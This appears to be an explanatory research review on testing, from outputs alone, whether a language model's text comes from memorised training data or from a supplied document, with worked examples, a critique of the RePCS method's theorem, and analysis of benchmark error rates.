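# Testing from outputs alone whether a language model is reciting memorised text or using the text it was given

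## What the audit asks and what the auditor can see

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The wording of a passage it writes may come from that training or from text supplied with the request. Researchers have developed tests that try to tell which by sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs.

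Suppose a user gives an assistant a news article and asks for its main points. The answer contains 60 consecutive words of the article. The article had been on the open web for two years before the developer gathered the model's training data, so that data probably contained it too.

There are four possible explanations. The model may have copied the words from the article in its input. It may have reproduced them from memory, in which case it could have produced them without being given the article. Both may have contributed. For example, the article may prompt the passage, while memory from training keeps the wording exact where the model would otherwise have paraphrased. Or the model may have used neither and arrived at the words by ordinary prediction, because news prose is full of stock sentences. This last explanation is implausible for 60 words in a row but quite likely for the eight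 words in which a company declines to comment.

The source of an output can be memory, supplied context, both, or ordinary prediction. Supplied context means everything in the model's input for a request, including the user's text, any documents a search step has added, and hidden instructions from the operator.

### How a model comes to produce a passage

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model might split "This is preposterous!" into six tokens, three of them for the long word (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "once upon a", an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model with fairy tales in its training data will probably give "time" the highest probability. The system picks a token, adds it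 to the sequence and repeats. Some systems always pick the most probable token. Others draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same request can return different words on different runs.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Suppose the 60 words of the news article come to 80 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is good prediction, the passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.45. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a long passage verbatim unless it is nearly certain of almost every token. Either memorisation or a copy of the text in the input can make it that certain.

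Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts the next token well across the training data. Anything the model retains of a document afterwards is in those parameters. The prompt is the input for a single request and does not change the parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search layer fetches passages from an outside collection and adds them to the prompt. *RePCS* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as meant to give answers current facts and citations that a reader can check. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside collection often overlaps with the training data. Cases like the news article, where the same text is in both the training data and the prompt, are therefore common.

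### Three questions that look like one

People who ask whether a model "just memorised" the article may be asking whether the article was in the training data, whether the model has memorised it, or whether these particular 60 words came from memory. A model may not have memorised an article that was in its training data, and even if it has, these 60 words may not have come from memory.

A text is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. Near-copies count as the same text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) defend this convention in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, arguing that a model that has processed a near-duplicate has in effect processed the content. The convention matters for news because an article can enter the training data through a blog that copied it, even if the publisher kept its own site out.

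Only some training text counts as memorised, meaning that the model gives it a probability too high for general predictability to explain. Most training text does not visibly meet that standard. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of an open model, OLMo 2 32B. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage (the prefix) and checked whether its most probable continuation exactly matched the next 50 (the suffix). It did for 0.74% of the passages. When they required only 10 matching tokens, the rate rose to 7.54%, but the model also completed 1.84% of comparable passages from entries dated after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorised. Ordinary prediction would therefore account for about a quarter of the 10-token matches, so such tests need thresholds calibrated on text the model has never seen. A failed match is only weak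 evidence that a passage was not memorised, because a model can hold text that a given prompt does not bring out.

Extraction means getting memorised text out of a model by prompting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the word only when the user is trying to get the text, and use "regurgitation" for any near-exact copy of training data in an output, whatever the user wanted. They treat memorisation as a property of the model that arises during training, before the model regurgitates anything. A model can memorise much more text than anyone could extract from it. Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met their threshold for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim with reasonable confidence within 100,000 attempts.

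Even if the auditor shows that the model memorised the news article, the model may still have copied the 60 words from the prompt, because the article was also there and capable models copy well. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages given in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it succeeded equally often on both.

A model may also have something in memory without using it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value, such as a date, in retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the original value without any passages for 220 answers. With the altered passages, it gave the false value in 191 of these cases and the original in 29. These answers were single facts, and the ratio may be quite different for running prose. Yu and colleagues state explicitly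 that membership makes recall possible but does not show that it happened.

Knowing that an article was absent from the training data is more informative than knowing it was present. If neither the article nor a near-copy was in the data, the model cannot have memorised or recited it. But developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so an outsider can rarely confirm that an article was absent.

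### Who wants to know

Rights holders mostly need answers about membership and memorisation. *The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that GPT models had memorised its articles. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that in the newspaper's examples, the model was given the opening of an article and produced hundreds of words of the rest, with scattered changes. OpenAI called such prompting misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that a memorised article is already a copy inside the model, whether or not anyone prompts the model to produce it. The 60 words in the assistant's answer are weak evidence for such a claimant, because the defendant can point out that the article was in the prompt.

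Evaluators worry about contaminated tests because, if benchmark questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall instead of ability. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark data, copyrighted books and personal information among the things that developers cannot fully keep out of training sets.

The problem is hardest for operators of retrieval systems, because they care about the source of each answer as it is sent. Le and colleagues consider telecommunications networks, where a model is supposed to fetch live measurements before a controller adjusts power or reallocates spectrum. If the model answers from its training instead, it will pass on stale facts, and nothing in the output will signal an error.

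### Supporting an answer and causing it

Operators usually check whether the cited document agrees with the answer, which doesn't show whether the document influenced the answer. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it influenced the model to produce that statement. They note that some users need both kinds. For example, a lawyer with a machine-drafted document has to know that it follows local law and which earlier documents its concepts came from.

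Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a system that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the document had a causal effect on the answer. The model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output, including the citation, is the same in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. Abbas and colleagues report much lower figures, from 1.2% to 15.7% across six models, but they tested different models and counted claims containing a value they could alter, so the two results do not contradict each other. When they ran a standard automatic support check on those claims, it separated remembered from retrieved claims no better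 than chance.

A source can also cause a statement that it doesn't support. As *ContextCite* (2024) points out, if a model misreads a sentence in its input and states something false, a search for supporting sources finds nothing, while a search for causes should find the misread sentence. A document can also fully support an answer yet appear to have had no effect on it. Many attribution methods remove a passage and measure how much the model's response changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) shows that a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may already have learned its content in training. In the paper's example, a line of software documentation correctly answers a programmer's question and still scores low. The news article fully supports the model's output whether the model recited it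 from memory or used its input, and where each would produce the same 60 words, reading them more closely cannot show which one did.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can do about this depends on what the system returns. With text-only access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the generated text. A less restricted interface also returns token probabilities, the numbers the model assigned to possible next tokens. Full access also includes the parameters and the internal states, which are the intermediate values the model computes to produce its output. Janicki and colleagues use the common labels black-box, gray-box and white-box for these levels.

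Papers use the labels inconsistently, and a method called "black-box" in a title or abstract may need more than text. Le and colleagues present their method as black-box, but at each position it inspects, it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary with and without the retrieved passages. In one part of their paper, Yu and colleagues use "black-box" only for text comparison, but in another they apply it to baselines that need token probabilities. Chang and Bergen describe a black box as something that returns probability distributions.

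Auditors can't always get token probabilities from the best-known commercial systems. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a documentation page on sending OpenAI-style requests to Claude, lists the field for requesting them as ignored. A contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error that models in the GPT-5 series return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

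An auditor who sees only the output text can still estimate an output's probability by repeating the request and counting how often that output appears, but this is practical only for fairly likely outputs. If a continuation has a probability of one in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Reading the error rates

Suppose a test for memorised text runs on 100 passages that a model has memorised and 100 that it has not. It flags 60 of the memorised passages and 5 of the others. Its true-positive rate is 60%, and its false-positive rate, the share of unmemorised passages that it flags, is 5%. A stricter threshold would lower both rates.

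Most tests produce a score, and the AUC (area under the curve) summarises how well that score ranks cases across all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three memorised passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three passages that were not memorised score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The memorised passage scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

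In these studies, membership tests worked better when they had more access to the model. Janicki and colleagues ran text-only tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got AUCs of about 0.5. Yu and colleagues tested whether a supplied document had been in the training data of nine open models. Methods based on token probabilities reached 0.55 to 0.60, while their own method, which uses internal states, reached 0.71 to 0.95.

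A test with a respectable AUC can still raise mostly false flags when memorised passages are rare. If the test that flags 60% of memorised passages and 5% of others is run on 1,000 passages, 40 of them memorised, it raises 24 correct flags and 48 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is one third. Abbas and colleagues had this problem with a detector for claims that came from memory, which averaged an AUC of 0.79 but never had a precision above 0.45. They also calculate that if a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when precision exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). When the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is one half, and their detector fell short of it on every model. For an operator who considers a missed case three times as bad, the threshold is one quarter.

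## What outputs can reveal in principle

An auditor with text-only access can change the input and see whether the output changes. In a context-removal test, the auditor runs the same request with and without the supplied document. In an altered-context test, the auditor changes a detail in the document, such as a date, and checks whether the output follows. The meaning of either result depends on whether the model could have produced the passage from memory and whether it could have produced it from the document.

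### When either source would have been enough

Memory is enough to produce a passage if the model would give that passage in answer to the request without the document. Context is enough if a model with no memory of the passage would produce it when given the document. This gives four cases: both are enough, only memory is, only context is, or neither is.

| | Context suffices | Context does not suffice |
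|---|---|---|
| Memory suffices | Remove the document: the passage still appears. Alter it: the output may follow the change or keep the original. | Remove the document: the passage still appears. Alter it: the passage stays as it was. |
| Memory does not suffice | Remove the document: the passage disappears. Alter it: the output follows the change. | Remove the document: the passage disappears, if it appeared at all. Alter it: the effect depends on what the document contributed. |

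"Memory" in this table has to include ordinary prediction, because a stock phrase also survives the removal of the document.

The two are easy to tell apart when an article was published after the model's training, because the model can get the wording only from the copy it was given. Removing that copy makes the passage disappear from the output, and changing a date in the copy changes the date in the output.

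Results are easier to misread when the model needs both the document and its memory. Suppose a document quotes the first line of a poem, and the model writes the other thirteen from memory. Without the document, the model would not have produced those lines, so the removal test correctly indicates that it needed the document, but only as a cue. The auditor can catch this by checking whether the thirteen lines appear in the document.

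The hardest case is text that the model has memorised and has also been given. The news article with the 60 copied words may be an example. If the auditor takes the article away and the model still writes the 60 words, memory was enough to produce them. But when the article was there, the model may have used both the article and its memory.

A second experiment that left the article in place and removed the memory would help, but the auditor can't run it. As Trinh and colleagues write, "removing a context segment does not remove the learned information". They instead train a copy of an open model on chosen texts and compare it with the original, which an outsider cannot do with a commercial system.

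Altering the document is a partial substitute, because it makes the document disagree with the memorised text. But the two agreed in the run that the auditor wants to explain, and a model may behave differently when they disagree. Abbas and colleagues, who label answers by whether they follow a planted value, concede that a model might use a passage and still resist an edit to it. A model that rejects a wildly wrong date, for example, may still have used the document. They say they measure "resistance to contradicting evidence".

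Information theory has names for these cases. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) sets out a scheme that splits the information two variables carry about a target into four parts. Each variable may have unique information, the two may share redundant information, and some information may be synergistic, meaning that it emerges only when both are present. Let the target A be the output, X the document and Y the model's memory. The information that the document adds when memory is already there is then

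I(A; X | Y) = unique information in X + synergistic information.

The redundant part, which is the information available from both memory and the given text, drops out. A removal test also misses it, because taking away the given text leaves the memory in place. The scheme provides only vocabulary here, since its quantities are averages over changing variables and a deployed model's memory is fixed.

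### Scoring one token at a time

Token probabilities allow a finer comparison. For each token in the output, the auditor can compute

score = log P(token | context, question, earlier output) − log P(token | question, earlier output).

A positive score means the document made the token more probable. A score near zero means the token was about as probable without the document. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and doubling the probability adds about 0.69.

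The score comes from research on machine translation. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) proposed a version averaged over a corpus. It compared a single model with and without the surrounding text, because comparing two models would mix the effect of the context with differences in architecture or training. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extended the measure to single sentences and words. Scores from different papers may have opposite signs, because *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which makes the score negative when the context helps.

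The score's weakness comes from the words "earlier output". Suppose a model has memorised the sentence "Grey gulls followed the last ferry out of Harwich", which is also in the supplied article. A user asks how the article begins, and the model writes the sentence. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | With the article | Without the article | Score (nats) |
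|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.40 |
| gulls | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| followed | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| last | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| ferry | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| out | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Harwich | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The article seems to make almost no difference from the fourth word on because the calculation removed only the article and left "Grey gulls followed" in the output. Those three words are enough for the model to continue the sentence from memory. The low scores therefore show only that the model could have finished the sentence without the article once it had the opening. They would be the same if the model had copied every word from the article.

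If the model had not memorised the sentence, the later words would still have high scores. Without the article, "Harwich" might have a probability of 0.0005 after "the last ferry out of", which gives a score of about 7.6. So a run of low scores late in a passage indicates that the model could predict the text, but not that it ignored the document.

Adding up the scores avoids part of the problem. The total, about 10.2 nats, equals the difference in log probability for the whole sentence, which has a probability of 0.53 with the article and about 0.00002 without it. By this measure the article had a large effect, but almost all of the total comes from the first three words, where the article determined which sentence the model would write. The total can't show whether the model took the remaining words from the article or from memory.

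*ContextCite*, which scores the parts of a document by removing them, also keeps the earlier part of the response in place when it scores a later statement. In its example, a response gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The birth year visibly depends on the document, but the age may appear not to, because the model can work it out from the sentence it has just written.

High scores can mislead too. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference to express an earlier finding that words tend to become more probable simply because they appear in the context. A modest positive score may therefore reflect only that a word is present, not that the model used what the document says. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) points out that ratios of this kind are too sensitive when probabilities are close to zero. A token that rises from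 one in a million to one in a hundred gets the same score as a token that rises from one in ten thousand to certainty, though the model would still rarely write the first token.

Abbas and colleagues measured how much this limits detection. They compared the model's output at the disputed value with and without the documents, and used the comparison to predict which source the model would follow when they altered the documents. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.776 overall, 0.812 for values the model could not produce without the documents, and 0.651 for values it could. The comparison was least predictive when the value was available from both memory and the documents, which is when an auditor most needs it. They attribute this to the comparison measuring what the model knew rather than what it used.

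### The mixture model behind RePCS

RePCS, the method of Le and colleagues, turns the comparison into a test for whole answers, with a theorem to support it. If the token probabilities with and without the retrieved passages are close, it flags the answer as memorised. The theorem starts from this model of how a document affects an answer:

P_rag = (1 − η) P_para + η Q.

P_rag is the model's probability distribution over tokens when it has the passages. P_para is its distribution when it has only the question, which comes from its parameters. Q is the distribution it would have if it attended only to the passages. The weight of the passages is η (eta), which ranges from 0, where they have no effect, to 1, where they replace memory completely.

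The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P_para to P_rag, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P_rag ‖ P_para) = Σ P_rag log(P_rag / P_para).

At a single position in the text, this score is the average of the token-level score over all the tokens the model might write there, weighted by their probabilities when the model has the passages. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The theorem limits the score to at most η²/(2(1 − η)) when η is at most ½. At η = 0.1 this limit is about 0.0056 nats, which Le and colleagues consider too small to tell from rounding error. They treat a score below that limit as a sign of memorisation "with high confidence".

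That inference fails even if the theorem is true. Suppose the passages and the model's memory support the same answer with the same confidence, so that Q = P_para. Then

P_rag = (1 − η) P_para + η P_para = P_para,

and the score is zero for every value of η, including 1. A model that took its answer entirely from the passages would get the same score as one that ignored them. The theorem runs from low influence to a low score, but the test needs to run from a low score to low influence. To close the gap, Le and colleagues assume that questions the model has not memorised score higher on average than those it has. The assumption is reasonable when the passages contain news to the model, but for doubly available text they contain none.

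The theorem is also false as stated. Take a vocabulary of two tokens. From memory the model gives them probabilities P_para = (0.001, 0.999). The passages point entirely to the first token, so Q = (1, 0), and their weight is η = 0.1. Then

P_rag = 0.9 × (0.001, 0.999) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1009, 0.8991),

KL = 0.1009 × ln(0.1009/0.001) + 0.8991 × ln(0.8991/0.999) ≈ 0.466 − 0.095 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The true value is more than 60 times the claimed ceiling of 0.0056. In one plot, Le and colleagues multiply the ceiling by the number of tokens they inspect. For the 64 tokens of their standard setting, this gives a ceiling of 0.356 nats for the whole answer, which this one token exceeds. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a lower bound for two-outcome distributions that confirms the failure without computing the divergence. Here the bound is about 0.069 nats, twelve times the claimed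 ceiling.

The error is in the appendix that proves the theorem. The proof treats the divergence as a function of η and bounds its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes. At η = 0 the second derivative equals the chi-squared divergence between Q and P_para:

χ²(Q ‖ P_para) = Σ (Q − P_para)² / P_para.

The paper asserts that the chi-squared divergence is at most 1/(1 − η)², but this bound is unjustified because the divergence depends on Q and P_para, not on η. A token that is likely under Q and very unlikely under P_para can make the divergence arbitrarily large. In the example it is 999, while the paper's limit is 1.23.

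The argument can be repaired. For larger η the second derivative is at most χ²/(1 − η), which gives

KL(P_rag ‖ P_para) ≤ η² χ²(Q ‖ P_para) / (2(1 − η)).

The published bound leaves out the factor χ², so it holds only when that factor is at most 1, meaning the passages and memory already roughly agree. *On The Chain Rule Optimal Transport Distance* (2018) proves the related general result that a Kullback–Leibler divergence never exceeds the corresponding chi-squared divergence, which also has no fixed upper limit.

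The mistake matters for the telecommunications operators whom Le and colleagues have in mind. In the example, the model still gives its remembered token a probability of 0.90 and would usually write it, whatever the fresh measurement is. An operator who trusted the theorem would take a score of 0.37 as proof that the passages had a weight well above 0.1, and might accept an outdated answer.

The operator also cannot recover η from P_para and P_rag. For example, P_para = (0.001, 0.999) and P_rag = (0.1009, 0.8991) fit η = 0.1 with Q = (1, 0), η = 0.2 with Q = (0.5005, 0.4995), and η = 1 with Q = P_rag equally well. Le and colleagues say that η is identifiable when Q and P_para give non-zero probability to different tokens. But the operator never observes Q, and in a standard language model every token has some probability under both Q and P_para.

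The mixture is a simplification. Le and colleagues justify it by supposing that the model's internal states with the passages are a weighted average of its states from the two sources. But averaging the states would average the logarithms of the probabilities, apart from a rescaling, rather than the probabilities themselves. Under either kind of averaging, if the two sources give identical distributions, the result is that same distribution whatever the weights, so the outputs can't show how much the model relied on each source.

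RePCS may still be useful as a rough way of ranking answers, and Le and colleagues report an AUC of 0.918 on a benchmark of network questions. But the evidence for it has to come from experiments, because the theorem doesn't guarantee its results.

### Text that both sources would produce

Yu and colleagues describe an attribution blind spot, which arises where "parametric memory and retrieved context agree on the surface". They write that monitoring outputs "cannot distinguish read-from-context from recalled-from-parameters" if either source would have given equally plausible text. They also state that nobody can verify from outputs alone whether a model uses its documents. That claim is too broad, because outputs are informative when the two sources would give different text.

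If a model would produce the same text by reciting from memory as by using the document it was given, no test of that single output can tell which it did. It is harder to say whether an auditor could find out by sending many requests with the document removed or altered.

Two models that have both memorised the news article could produce the same outputs in different ways. Model A copies from a document whenever it has one and recites from memory only when it has none. Model B compares the document with its memory, then recites if they agree and copies if they differ. Given the original article, both write the same 60 words. Without it, both recite them. Given a copy with a changed date, both write the new date. If their token probabilities also match, no series of requests can distinguish them, even though A copies the 60 words when given the original article and B recites them.

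Model B also used the document, since it had to read it to find out whether it agreed with the memorised text. Whether a model used the document is therefore a different question from whether its wording came from memory, and neither can be answered from outputs alone when the text is available from both sources.

Real models need not resemble A or B, but the example shows that an auditor who reasons from altered documents to the original must assume the model treats both the same way. Under that assumption, a model whose answers reflect 95 of 100 small edits probably uses its documents most of the time. The assumption may well be true, but the auditor can't check it from outputs.

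Even complete token probabilities may not show whether a model is using a document in the prompt or information stored in its parameters. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that, for the usual designs of language model, a change to the parameters can exactly reproduce the next-token distribution that a given context would produce. The equivalence holds for only one specific preceding text at a time and fails when the model generates text freely, so it applies to a single prediction but not to a series of requests. The paper also does not show that ordinary training makes such a change.

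Even the internal-state method of Yu and colleagues tests only for membership in the training data, not for the source of any one answer. They say that testing for the source would require experiments that force a model to use either its context or its memory, so that the true source is known.

### What output tests can establish

An auditor can show that a model's memory is enough to reproduce a passage, which is what a publisher with a memorisation claim needs. If the model writes a passage as long as 60 words verbatim without being given the document, a single success is strong evidence. The document must not appear anywhere in the context, including earlier turns of the conversation, search results and hidden instructions. The auditor also has to report what the prompt contained. If it included the article's first 50 words, the auditor has shown only that memory is enough given those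 words, and the model might never have started the passage without them.

An auditor can also show that the model needs the document to produce a passage, though only for the prompts tried. If the model produces the passage when given the document but in none of 300 independent runs without it, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would produce the passage without the document less than about 1% of the time.

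The result also depends on how the auditor removes text. *ContextCite* notes that if several passages contain the same information, the response may change only when all of them are removed, so removing them one at a time can make each look unnecessary. Removing text can also change the meaning of what is left. In the paper's example, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If the answer changes after such a cut, the cause may be the new meaning rather than the lost information.

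Finally, an auditor can find out whether a model follows its memory or the document when the two conflict, provided that the model has memorised the relevant fact. A model that repeats a false founding date from a document may favour documents over its memory, or it may never have learned the true date. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) therefore first tested recall without a conflicting document, using 2,146 prompts per model. On some kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, small models gave the right answer rarely or almost never.

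Even that baseline depends on the level of access. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the same small models assigned to the right answer and a random wrong one, the models favoured the right answer at least half the time in every category. Guessing would be right half the time, so results near half show little, but results well above half indicate knowledge that the generated text did not reveal. An auditor who could see only the text would count such a model as having no memory of the fact.

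Knowing whether a model uses the document or its memory when the two conflict is most useful to the operator of a retrieval system, because an altered document recreates the situation where the model might pass on an outdated fact. When the document and the memory agree, the user gets the same answer from either.

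## Experiments that remove or alter the supplied document

RePCS is a context-removal test based on token probabilities. Its theorem fails, so the evidence for it comes from an experiment in which Le and colleagues ran it on questions about wireless networks.

### RePCS as a procedure

The operator first calibrates the test on about 500 "clean" questions, whose answers were not in the model's training data. For each question, the search layer fetches passages and the model answers twice, once with the passages and once with only the question. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two runs' token probabilities, summed over the first 64 tokens. Clean questions should score high because the model needs the passages to answer them. The operator sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of these scores.

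RePCS then does the same two runs for each live query and flags the answer as memorised if the score is below the threshold. If live queries resemble the calibration questions, the test should wrongly flag about 5% of the answers that did not come from memory.

An auditor with text-only access can't run this test, because it needs token probabilities. The test also has a weakness that better access would not fix. The two runs appear to generate separate answers, since Le and colleagues describe the added computation as one more full generation. If those answers are worded differently, the score compares predictions about different sentences. A model that has memorised a channel width might write "The channel is 20 MHz wide" in one run and "It uses 20 MHz" in the other, and the score would be high even though both answers state the same memorised fact.

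### The wireless-network benchmark

The benchmark, Prompt-WNQA, has 10,000 questions about topics such as channel quality, interference and routing. Le and colleagues labelled 5,000 of them clean because the answers depended on fresh measurements they added after the models were trained. They labelled the other 5,000 contaminated because the answers appear verbatim in the benchmark's static knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

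RePCS reached an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.853 for its best rival, ReDeEP, which examines a model's internal activity. At the threshold where RePCS caught 95% of contaminated questions, Le and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 35.8%. By their counts, it missed 248 contaminated questions and wrongly flagged 1,786 of the 5,000 clean ones.

These figures measure how well RePCS separates the two kinds of question, which may differ from how well it separates memorised answers from others. An answer's presence in the knowledge graph doesn't show that a model had learned it. The paper on InstructGPT, one of the three models tested, came out a year before the 2023 benchmark, so that model may never have been trained on the graph. Le and colleagues ran every question without passages, but they don't report how many contaminated questions each model answered correctly from memory. Part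 of the AUC may also reflect how easy the answers were to guess, since static facts about networks may be fairly predictable, while no model could guess a fresh measurement.

The reported error rate also doesn't match the design. Le and colleagues say they fixed the threshold on 500 calibration questions and kept it for all tests, but their counts come from the threshold that catches 95% of contaminated questions. If the thresholds are the same, the false-positive rate was seven times the 5% target. If they differ, the paper never reports how many contaminated questions RePCS catches at the threshold an operator would use. In either case, the results don't support the paper's statement that the counts align with its theoretical guarantees.

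If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, RePCS's AUC of 0.918 implies that it would catch only about 63% of contaminated questions at a false-positive rate of 5%. The same assumption gives a false-positive rate of about 37% at 95% detection, which is close to the reported rate.

Of the 5,000 contaminated questions, 1,000 are paraphrases of others. Le and colleagues included them to check that RePCS still works when the wording changes, but give no separate result for them. If all 248 missed questions were paraphrases, RePCS would have caught only about 75% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases reword only the questions, so even a good result would not show how RePCS handles a paraphrased answer or document.

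### How many flags would be right

Half of the benchmark's questions are contaminated, so about 73% of the flags were correct at the setting that catches 95% of memorised answers. A live system may have a far smaller share of memorised answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are memorised, the test flags 95 of them and 322 (35.8%) of the other 900, so only about 23% of its 417 flags are correct.

Under the rule that Abbas and colleagues derived, acting on such flags is worthwhile only if missing a memorised answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false flag. That may be true for a network controller that adjusts power based on the answer. For most other uses, the stricter setting would be better, with an estimated 63% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate. It would raise 63 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 58% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 37 of the 100 memorised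 answers.

### What a run without the document measures

Every removal test uses the run without the document as a measure of what the model can produce from memory. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested how much that measure depends on the surrounding text. They drew 50,000 passages at random from web pages in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They gave three open models a prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens from each passage and computed the probability of the next 32 tokens.

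Satvaty and colleagues tested each prefix with nothing before it, with the most closely related document from a collection of about 68,000, and with the least related one. The documents came from different parts of the Pile than the passages did, so they served as context rather than a source to copy. A passage counted as exposed if the model gave its suffix a probability above about one in nine million. This threshold is low, but they point out that an attacker can automate millions of attempts.

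The table compares runs with no document to runs with a related document. The last three columns follow from the set sizes and overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

| Model and prefix length | Exposed with no document | Exposed with a related document | Exposed in both | Only with no document | Only with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
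| Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 32 tokens | 87 | 74 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 128 tokens | 582 | 592 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B, 32 tokens | 44 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B, 128 tokens | 571 | 567 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

Most exposed passages stayed exposed whatever came before the prefix, and this stable core grew with the length of the prefix. Of the passages exposed on Llama without a document, 76% stayed exposed with a related document when the prefix had 32 tokens, and 96% did when it had 128.

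Most passages that changed status already had a probability near the threshold. Totals can obscure these changes. Falcon exposed 44 short-prefix passages both with and without the related document, but seven of the 44 were different. Adding a related document did not always reduce exposure, and with long prefixes Llama and OLMo exposed slightly more passages with one than without.

The newly exposed passages matter most for a removal test, because a run without the document misses them. One is from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Given only the opening lines, Llama assigned the next lines a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. When the retrieved text began with a forum question about a word for someone who loves silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700. An auditor who tested only the opening lines would conclude that the model had not memorised the next lines well enough to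 produce them.

Preceding text can also sharply lower the probability. Llama gave some boilerplate from a business directory a probability of about one in 17 when nothing came before the prefix, and practically zero when the prefix followed a forum question about plotting statistical factors. Satvaty and colleagues chose their printed examples because the changes were large, and changes this large that crossed the threshold were rare.

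The experiment had no comparison with text the models had never seen, so some of the exposed passages may not be memorised. In one printed example, the suffix repeats sentences from the prefix, which the model could have copied. The counts therefore mix memorisation with ordinary prediction, but the evidence that surrounding text changes the result still holds.

The format of the request had an even larger effect. When Satvaty and colleagues used a chat template, with the marker that opens the assistant's turn between the prefix and the suffix, measured memorisation fell sharply on all three models. The model then had to begin a reply with the suffix instead of continuing a text. Auditors of commercial chat systems usually have to work in this format, so their no-document runs probably understate what the model has memorised.

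All this makes a failure to recite even weaker evidence that the model could not have produced the passage from memory alone. An auditor can make failures more informative by also replacing the document with several others that don't contain the passage. The auditor should still keep the empty run, because substitutes can suppress recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier work in which an irrelevant passage made models disregard an answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases. A long verbatim passage in any of these runs is still strong evidence of memory.

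### Changing one detail

Altered-context tests are for answers that the model could give without the document. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" both when the document says so and when it is about the capital of Canada. If the document says France's capital is Tokyo and the instructions tell the model to use relevant documents, it answers "Tokyo".

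Suppose a user's article says that a bridge opened in 1987. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for the year without the article, 20 times. If the model usually says 1987, it can produce the year from memory or by a good guess.
2. Make an altered copy that says 1984 wherever the article says 1987. Any detail that implies the old date, such as a thirtieth anniversary in 2017, has to change too.
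3. Make a control copy that keeps 1987 but rewords about as much of the text.
4. Ask the same question 20 times with each version: the original, the altered copy and the control.
5. Count the answers that say 1984, the answers that say 1987, and those that give neither.

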